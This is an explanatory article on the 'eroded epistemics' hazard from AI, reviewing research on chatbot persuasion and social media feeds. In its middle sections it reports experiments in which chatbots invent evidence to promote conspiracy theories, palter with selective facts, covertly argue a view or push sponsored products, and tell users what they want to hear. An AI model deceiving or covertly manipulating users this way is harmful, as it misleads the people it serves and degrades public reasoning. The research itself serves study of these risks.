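# Eroded Epistemics: Hendrycks and Mazeika's Hazard of AI-Degraded Collective Reasoning

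## What Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote, and why they call it an existential hazard

Eroded epistemics is a danger that some researchers expect from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They think AI systems that mass-produce misinformation, or that are too persuasive, would make humanity less rational and worse at making decisions together. "Epistemics" means how well a person, institution or society forms accurate beliefs and reasons from them to decisions. The phrase "eroded epistemics" comes from Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, machine-learning researchers who were then at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, respectively.

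In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) include eroded epistemics in a list of eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" that could contribute to existential risk from AI. They define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm, and an existential risk as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Extinction or a permanent dictatorship would do this. The other seven entries are weaponisation, enfeeblement, proxy misspecification, value lock-in, emergent functionality (abilities that a system develops without anyone planning them), deception and power-seeking.

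### The 2022 entry

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the hazard in five sentences. One, in the body of the paper, gives the outcome as a loss of rationality due to "a deluge of misinformation" or to manipulative AI systems. The other four, in an appendix, sketch how this might happen. States, parties and other organisations already use technology to persuade people of their beliefs. Strong AI could let them run large-scale campaigns of disinformation (false content spread on purpose), with each message tailored to its reader. AI could also generate arguments of its own that play on primal human responses and inflame crowds.

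Hendrycks and Mazeika name four harms that could follow: worse collective decisions, radicalised individuals, derailed moral progress, and the loss of "consensus reality", the facts that opponents still accept in common. They do not say how much of any of these it would take to endanger humanity. The harm to moral progress is the least obvious of the four, but elsewhere in the paper they argue that humanity's moral development is probably unfinished and that a moral catastrophe may be going on unnoticed today. On that view, a society that argues badly fails to correct its moral mistakes. The entry cites no studies, while the appendix entry on weaponisation cites five sources.

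Two other hazards on the list, enfeeblement and proxy misspecification, are easy to confuse with eroded epistemics. Enfeeblement happens when people hand so many important functions to machines that they lose the know-how to perform them and eventually the ability to govern themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare it to the film *WALL-E*. An enfeebled population might hold no false beliefs, but it would have little reason to learn anything. Proxy misspecification happens when systems pursue a measurable stand-in for what people value. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention objectives such as watch time and clicks, and observe that well-meant objectives have led people down conspiracy-theory "rabbit holes".

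Hendrycks and Mazeika sort hazards by cause, so damage to public reasoning falls under several of their headings. If a propagandist's chatbot radicalises someone, the case belongs under eroded epistemics, but if a video feed optimised for watch time does the same, it belongs under proxy misspecification. Research on feeds is therefore relevant to the harm they fear, though not to the mechanism they had in mind.

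### Persuasive AIs in the 2023 overview

A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika returned to the subject with Thomas Woodside at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), written for a general audience, sorts the dangers into four groups: malicious use, competitive pressure (the "AI race"), organisational accidents, and systems that escape human control ("rogue AIs"). The center's public web page, *AI Risk*, also has headings for organisational risks and rogue AIs. The 2023 paper covers the earlier concern about epistemics in a section called "Persuasive AIs", which is grouped with bioterrorism under malicious use. Feeds still appear, but in the chapter on rogue AIs, as an example of "proxy gaming".

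Hendrycks and colleagues begin with yellow journalism, the American newspapers of the late 19th century that pushed for war with Spain because sensational war stories sold copies. They argue that when falsehoods flood public sources, some people believe them and others stop trusting mainstream accounts, and that both reactions harm society. AI removes the human labour from spreading falsehoods. Earlier social media bots needed human operators or ran on primitive text generators. A newer system can run continuously and write a different message for every reader, and it could deal with millions of people at once.

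Disinformation is more effective when people trust its source. By 2023, hundreds of thousands of people were paying for chatbots marketed as friends or lovers. These chatbots can learn a lot about their users from conversations or from access to email and files, and whoever controls them could use that knowledge to give users disinformation from a chatbot they regard as a friend.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that AI could leave a small part of society in control of the information that the rest trusts. Only a handful of companies and governments can build the most advanced systems, and they could use them to spread the narratives they prefer. Even if everyone has such systems, the flood of disinformation may drive people back to a small number of authoritative sources.

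Censorship could tighten that control, and it might begin as well-intentioned automated fact-checking. An authoritarian government could build a "fact-checking AI" that corrects most common misconceptions but gives false information about human rights violations. Even a fact-checker built in good faith might leave the public wholly dependent on it, and so exposed to its failures and to anyone who hacks it.

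Hendrycks and colleagues end by describing a world in which people's beliefs depend almost entirely on which AI systems they use. Because people never know whom to trust, they withdraw into ideological enclaves and suspect that anything from outside is a sophisticated lie. They lose consensus reality, and with it much of their ability to cooperate, take part in civil society and solve common problems.

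Hendrycks and Mazeika fear both that many people will flood the public with unreliable information and that a few will control what information the public gets. Measures to prevent one can lead to the other. The Center for AI Safety describes a "fine line between cacophony and censorship" in its *AI Safety Newsletter 11*, which summarises the overview.

"Malicious use" is a poor label for all this, because in the case of the honest fact-checker nobody means any harm and the public still ends up dependent. A sceptic could also draw on the historical example, since mass-market falsehood is more than a century old and American public life survived the newspapers that pushed for war. AI-generated falsehood would have to differ in degree, by being cheaper to produce, more personal and harder to escape. In 2023 the authors had little evidence of such a difference beyond the existence of bots and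 companion chatbots.

### From bad reasoning to existential risk

To connect a hazard with the harm it does, Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a formula from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common the source of danger is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage from that contact. Ability to cope is the capacity to deal with an accident or recover from it. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's example of car crashes, a driver can reduce the hazard by going slower, the exposure by choosing less dangerous roads, and the vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. They call the equation notional, and the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact.

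The formula is easy to apply to eroded epistemics, though Hendrycks and Mazeika do not do so. The hazard would be the volume and persuasive force of AI-made content. Exposure would be how many people see it and how often, and vulnerability would be how readily it changes their minds. The ability to cope would be the ability of courts, journalists, scientists and voters to find and correct errors.

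A stronger reading, though also an interpretation, is that poor collective reasoning may matter mainly because it lowers the ability to cope with *other* dangers. A government that cannot establish the facts, and whose public does not believe it, will manage a pandemic or a nuclear stand-off badly, whatever caused the crisis. Several passages support this reading. Hendrycks and colleagues write that persuasive AI would also reduce humanity's ability to discuss how to mitigate existential risks from AI. The 2022 paper calls for research on better decision-making among political leaders, on the grounds that the world has come closest to global catastrophe when leaders had to decide quickly and with passions inflamed, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

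But this reading leaves out part of the 2022 text. Hendrycks and Mazeika class poor epistemics as a "systemic" problem, and they write that work on such problems lowers hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For instance, they expect better epistemics to make conflict, and with it AI weapons, less likely. In their scheme, then, bad reasoning also helps to cause the other dangers.

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues make a similar argument from political science in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026. They start from the observation that AI makes plausible text easy to produce, while checking and answering it still takes a lot of work. An alignment technique can deal with a single toxic output, but a million coherent, rule-abiding submissions can overwhelm a public agency even if none of them contains a lie. They argue that if the institutions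 that govern AI weaken, society loses its ability to coordinate against catastrophic risks. They still distinguish these sociopolitical risks from existential ones.

### Would the damage be permanent?

An existential risk has to be permanent, and the case for eroded epistemics is weakest on this point. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so the ability to cope falls to zero and the formula gives an infinite risk. That follows for anything already known to be existential, but it doesn't show that eroded epistemics is. Whole societies have believed false things and later stopped believing them. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't give a threshold past which public reasoning could not recover, a timescale, or a probability. The odds they quote, single-digit percentages over the next century, are other researchers' estimates for AI x-risk as a whole.

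The 2023 paper describes one way the harm could become permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI manipulation could undermine democracy and so raise the risk of an irreversible totalitarian regime. Persuasion, surveillance and autonomous weapons would together lock in the control of a small group, and AI could also help the regime survive the dictator's death, when such governments have often fallen. In this account, however, surveillance, weapons and continuity of leadership make the regime permanent, and eroded reasoning only helps it gain power, which a coup might also do. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue in their list of frequently asked questions that present harms contribute to later catastrophes, but their examples are inequality and mass surveillance.

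A later survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), estimated the chance of a related danger, catastrophe from false or misleading information. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their estimates after seeing the group's. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts put the chance at 12.8%, compared with 21% for weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm. The estimates cover 2025 to 2030 and assume no additional safeguards.

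The number is high, but it measures catastrophic harm, which need not be existential. The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples of catastrophic harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. Humanity could recover from any of these. The risk category also includes ordinary AI errors, where no one is using the AI to persuade people.

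Hendrycks and Mazeika can defend themselves by pointing out that they call the hazards speculative and never claimed more. In the 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues say they would rather ask "what could go wrong?" before a catastrophe than react after it, and they concede that some of their scenarios are likelier than others and that some exclude each other. In the 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the demand for a straight causal line from a single root cause to a disaster, because complex systems fail through feedback and many indirect contributions. This is a fair defence of putting eroded epistemics on a list of hazards, but it doesn't help decide how high to rank it, since almost anything can count as an indirect contribution. In their rough scoring of research problems, they give work on improving epistemics two dots out of three for importance, and give anomaly detection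 and transparency three.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, a single abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse without recovery. She illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Distrust from years of disinformation then makes order harder to restore, which is what a low ability to cope would look like.

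Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The example shows how fast trouble spreads, but the dispute is about recovery, and the world recovered from the pandemic's disruption. She answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms by suggesting that people could monitor for critical thresholds. She leaves the task of locating those thresholds to other work, so the gap in the 2022 entry remains. Her paper makes it coherent to call eroded epistemics an existential hazard, but nobody knows how probable the collapse is.

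*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the same reasoning directly to knowledge, listing "epistemic erosion" among accumulative risks. In its account, no single AI system destroys shared knowledge, but synthetic material piles up faster than people can verify it, and the combined effect of many sensible-looking decisions is "perhaps" catastrophic.

### The 2026 restatement

In June 2026 thirty researchers, among them Kasirzadeh, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Gordon Pennycook, published a review titled *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026). They describe three mechanisms of epistemic decline and expect them to amplify one another.

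Persuasion and manipulation is the mechanism closest to the 2022 entry, but the review also counts unintended harm, such as sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a machine, which may weaken the person's own abilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika would have classed much of this as enfeeblement. Feedback loops arise when people and AI systems draw on each other's output, and AI systems also draw on the output of other AI systems, which narrows the range of ideas available to all of them. Yang and colleagues hold that these loops already make ideas more alike and may eventually fragment the public too. Growing sameness is a different problem from the hostile enclaves in the 2023 overview, and a society could suffer badly from it while keeping its consensus reality.

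The review is more hopeful than the earlier papers in one respect. It says AI could improve human reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default. Its view of the stakes is close to the ability-to-cope reading. It says humanity's capacity to get through both AI risks and other risks may depend on how epistemically resilient its institutions are.

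## Chatbots that argue: contests with expert persuaders and an eight-week field experiment

In 2023, worries about persuasive AI rested mostly on what such systems might do. *Artificial Influence* (2023), which Woodside wrote with Matthew Burtell, listed reasons why AI could out-persuade people: it does not tire, it has no reputation to lose, and it can draft many replies and send the best one. Researchers have since tested persuasion on tens of thousands of volunteers and found that chatbots do change minds. It is much less clear that they make people reason worse, as Hendrycks and Mazeika feared.

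### AI against canvassers and champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested leading AI models against expert persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments (with plans filed before data collection), which included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. Compared with that group, people who had talked to a persuasive AI moved about 13 points towards the position it argued for, a larger shift than any group of human persuaders produced.

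| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were former world champions. They picked the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual human had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

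The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To see whether this explained the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues first gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished.

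The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. That is a correlation over a small number of groups, and the slowdown changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Still, both results are consistent with the AI winning because it fits more facts, or things that look like facts, into a quarter of an hour.

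The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Participants were giving real money, but they had very little at stake. Changes in opinion may also be a poor guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, had found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but the conversations that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that led people to act.

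When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Is a changed opinion a worse one?

These results don't show that anyone reasoned badly, since a person who changes their mind after hearing 37 relevant facts about a policy may have responded rationally. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reason and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Only manipulation is clearly a form of epistemic erosion. Jones and Bergen add that the line may be hard to draw in practice, for instance when a speaker selects true facts to suit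 a case.

In *Language models are persuasive*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford argues that the research is good news for human rationality because the chatbots' persuasiveness depends on evidence and argument. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories, supports him. A chatbot that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one told to persuade. A chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument was far less effective.

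These findings count against two details of the 2022 entry. Hendrycks and Mazeika expected AI to generate arguments that play on primal human responses, but in these experiments most of the persuasive effect came from dense information. They also expected tailored messages to be more powerful. Felix Simon, who researches the social effects of AI at Oxford, reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK found that personalisation added little.

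But Stafford's argument requires that people can tell good evidence from bad, and participants mostly could not. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had made things up. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), the 42,000-person study that Hackenburg also led, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

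Hackenburg and colleagues also don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, which would be poor reasoning because anyone can pad a list.

People may also resist less when they know they are talking to a machine. In the experiments in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed a person had written them. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to persuade it because they assumed its position was fixed. Arguing back less is closer to eroded reasoning than a shift in opinion is, because people test claims partly by objecting to them. However, the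 topics were mild, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Policy positions have no agreed right answer, so a better test uses claims that are mostly false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. A fact-check in the first three of the four studies rated 91% of the theories false.

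In the first study, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o had almost the same effects. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation in which the chatbot invented evidence.

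So truth had no consistent advantage on average, though it had some among the people whose beliefs moved furthest. In the first study, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants in the first two studies rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger. Over all four studies, however, the ratings favoured the chatbot that argued against the theory, so the early result may not generalise.

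In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points when a second conversation rebutted the false claims, ending below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99% came down to 10%. This suggests that people who have been misled can still respond to evidence, which is a point against lasting damage. But the researchers immediately corrected everyone who had been misled, while a propagandist's audience would have to seek out a correction.

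In the third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, but hardly changed its power to argue against them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the chatbot didn't make its assigned case and often ended up arguing the other side. When it did make the case, it still had 64% of the ordinary model's effect, because it selected suggestive facts and left out their context, a practice called paltering. Fact-checkers would struggle with paltering because each statement can be true even when the conclusion is false.

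The fourth study compared four newer models that had explicit permission to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 increased belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this use, but most had not done so by early 2026.

Participants in that study also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot argued against their theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by about 22. The effects were much weaker when the chatbot promoted the theory. The proportion willing to post in favour rose by less than 9 points with Claude and with Grok, and neither rise was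 statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they half-believe in private. If that holds for real posts, it would give consensus reality some protection, because private beliefs spread only when people voice them.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments the researchers paid people to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three arms:

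- a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally;
- an unmodified chatbot;
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which an AI argued openly.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's attitudes vary. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, that is equivalent to 1 percentage point and 21 percentage points. (The 21 points refer to the share of people giving an answer, so they aren't comparable with the 13 points on Hackenburg's 0–100 scale.)

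The most likely reason for the gap is how much argument people encountered. Somebody who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may hardly ever mention economic policy, and the covert chatbot had to wait until they did. In the open conversation, the policy was the whole subject. Secrecy alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because *Just the Facts* found no detectable difference when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern. Models told to argue a side had a clear effect on people's views, while ordinary informational conversations with the same models had no detectable effect. The open conversation may also seem more persuasive because it came at the end of the experiment, so its effect had less time to fade.

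Covert influence may work better when the subject is certain to come up. Politics is a small part of most people's conversations, though shopping may not be. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied chatbots that secretly promoted sponsored books to people who had come to choose a book. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI can persuade people to make purchases.

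A hypothetical example shows what this means for a whole electorate. Suppose that 5% of voters hold one open conversation with a persuasive chatbot, and that each conversation is worth the full 21 points. The average shift across all voters is then

0.05 × 21 = 1.05 percentage points.

Doubling the chatbot's persuasive power would add as much as doubling its audience, which is why exposure is a separate term in the risk formula that Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed. If a rival campaign reached as many voters with an equally good chatbot, the two effects could cancel out. If opinions drifted back as they did in Hackenburg's follow-up, only about 0.15 points would remain some months later.

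One point can decide a close election, but a campaign that wins by a point has not made the electorate irrational. The 21 points also don't show that those voters reasoned badly, since a person can reasonably hold either view on the policy. The covert chatbot is more worrying for public reasoning, despite its small effect, because its users had no chance to allow for its bias.

### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

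Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to argue with it. Simon had made much the same case in September 2026, writing that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had accounted for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* by counting whether people receive a message as well as whether they accept it. Simon reports the result as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods, which is a useful but not revolutionary saving for a campaign.

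In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), written after the American midterm elections of November 2026, Karthik Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source. He looks for effects outside experiments and finds almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them. Even if every reply had led to a conversation that moved the voter 21 points, the average shift among targeted voters would have been under 0.4 points. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point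 scale of how far such campaigns spread.

The texting figure is his best evidence, because it measures the bottleneck directly. The polling argument is weaker, because polls miss for many reasons and a one-point effect of AI could easily go unnoticed in a four-point error. The advertising money doesn't measure how well chatbots persuade, since AI-generated advertisements aren't conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that conversations with AI persuade more effectively than standard campaign advertisements. Investigators can only report the influence operations they catch, and a successful covert campaign is presumably harder to catch than a clumsy one. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, which funded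 Hackenburg's experiments, lists recent cases, including extremist groups that use AI to scale up recruitment, but says that such cases don't reveal how effective the influence is. Tadepalli's flat "no" is therefore stronger than his evidence, though anyone who believes in large hidden effects still needs to provide evidence of them.

A second reply is that a trusted companion chatbot may persuade people when an unfamiliar one fails. Jones and Bergen warn that people who treat AI systems as colleagues or romantic partners may come to defer to them, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. A companion also gets attention easily because its users return on their own. The evidence on trust is mixed. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but that frequent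 users of AI were harder to persuade. Velez and colleagues gave people eight weeks with one chatbot, which is longer than any laboratory session but not equivalent to a friendship. Their chatbot also waited for its subject to come up, whereas a company or government that controlled a companion could have it raise the subject.

Use is also growing. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns trying out AI text messages to collect the views of more voters and, in some cases, to win them over. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. With an audience that large, the 5% in the example is plausible if people want to have the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or fade as those of single ones do.

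## Feed algorithms and fabricated news

It is hard to get people to argue with chatbots about politics, but social media feeds already have a daily audience. Hendrycks and Mazeika listed recommendation systems under proxy misspecification, but feeds also carry fabricated news, which belongs under eroded epistemics.

### How ranking could favour hostile or false posts

A feed algorithm typically predicts which posts a user will like, share or comment on, and puts those near the top. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible feedback loop in which people react to posts that match their politics, the algorithm shows them more of the same, and they grow more partisan. If angry and fabricated posts draw more reactions than careful reporting, they will also spread further, and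 people will learn to write more of them.

The evidence supports only part of this account. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that posts in the ranked feed on X, formerly Twitter, had about 13,200 likes on average, compared with 2,800 in a chronological feed. Political activists' posts appeared 27% more often in the ranked feed, and news organisations' posts 58% less often. But Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts on X drew no more engagement than moderate ones. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that Facebook's ranked feed in 2020 had more uncivil posts than a chronological one but fewer posts from untrustworthy sources. A company can also set its algorithm to rank unreliable sources lower, as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram,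 did in autumn 2020.

### Three experiments on real feeds

Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US presidential election. For three months, they showed a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first, while a control group kept the ranked feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms, according to figures in the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Posts from untrustworthy sources, which made up 2.6% of participants' Facebook feeds, increased by 69%, and uncivil posts fell by 43%. The researchers nevertheless detected no change in policy views, hostility to the other party or political knowledge.

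Meta changed the ranked feed while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of all news views. The control group's feed therefore probably contained less untrustworthy news than the feed people normally used.

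Piccardi and colleagues, whose study later appeared in *Science*, tested a much narrower change, using a browser extension that didn't require X's cooperation. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed the extension, which reordered their X feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added them for others for seven days. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

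Participants rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, ratings rose by 2.1 degrees among people who saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 among people who saw more. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of the national trend in partisan hostility. This comparison makes small shifts sound large, and their margins of error nearly included zero. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed, but this effect was no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. The researchers took the final ratings the next day, so they can't say whether the warmer feelings lasted.

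Gauthier and colleagues assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could test switching the algorithm on as well as off. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. These shifts seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political opinions, and neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

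### Why the results differ

Gauthier and colleagues think that a feed's effects last after people stop using it. People who got the ranked feed began following conservative activists, and users who left it kept following the accounts they had already followed. By 2020, Facebook's users had been using ranked feeds for years, so even a chronological feed drew on connections that the algorithm had helped to form. If this is right, Guess and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about how the ranked feed had already affected people. But Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out the possibility that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to a ranked one.

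The experiments also changed feeds in different ways. Guess and colleagues' chronological feed had less incivility but more untrustworthy content, and the two effects could have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to flagged posts by 91% in one group, whereas in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, X's own algorithm only raised the conservative share of posts from about 15% to 17%. This may be why Piccardi and colleagues found a change in partisan hostility and Gauthier and colleagues didn't. The platforms also differed in political content, which made up about half of the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected but 13.5% of the Facebook feeds in the 2020 experiment.

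All three teams changed the feeds of scattered individuals and left everyone else's alone. Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. In *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*, the political scientist Kevin Munger expects ranking to have its largest effects on people who post, because they adapt to whatever their audience rewards. Changing one reader's feed doesn't alter those rewards. The experiments could therefore miss most of what ranking does to a society, though this doesn't show that the missing effect is large or harmful.

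### Tests of what people believe

Guess and colleagues tested what people knew about the campaign and recent news. The two experiments on X measured only opinions and feelings, so, like most of the chatbot experiments, they don't show whether anyone reasoned worse.

A later experiment from the Meta project comes closer to the harm that Hendrycks and Mazeika described. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut participants' exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% for three months. Nearly 16,000 people took part. The reduction had no measurable effect on belief in false claims or on the ability to tell true claims from false ones, even among people who had seen the most content from such sources.

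There was little to remove, however. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, puts the cut at about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The researchers also counted a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checkers had caught it at least twice. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading vaccine content had 46 times the total impact of the content fact-checkers caught. Exposure also varied widely between users. The median Facebook user got 1.1% of what they saw from untrustworthy sources, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all such content.

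People's beliefs may depend more on how much true news they see. In an experiment with 3,395 Instagram and WhatsApp users in France and Germany, which UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?* describes, more mainstream news in people's feeds helped them distinguish true stories from false ones. Another part of the Meta project removed all reshared posts from participants' feeds. This reduced untrustworthy content by 31%, but participants ended up knowing less about the news, probably because true stories also travel by resharing. (Iyer reports that the loss was clear among participants but not in the estimate for Facebook users as a whole.)

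Jason Reifler of the University of Southampton and his co-authors found something similar outside an experiment, using surveys and browsing records to study the myth that fraud decided the 2020 US election. Most Trump supporters had encountered little content about fraud of any kind, but they were less likely than Biden supporters to see articles that rebutted the claims.

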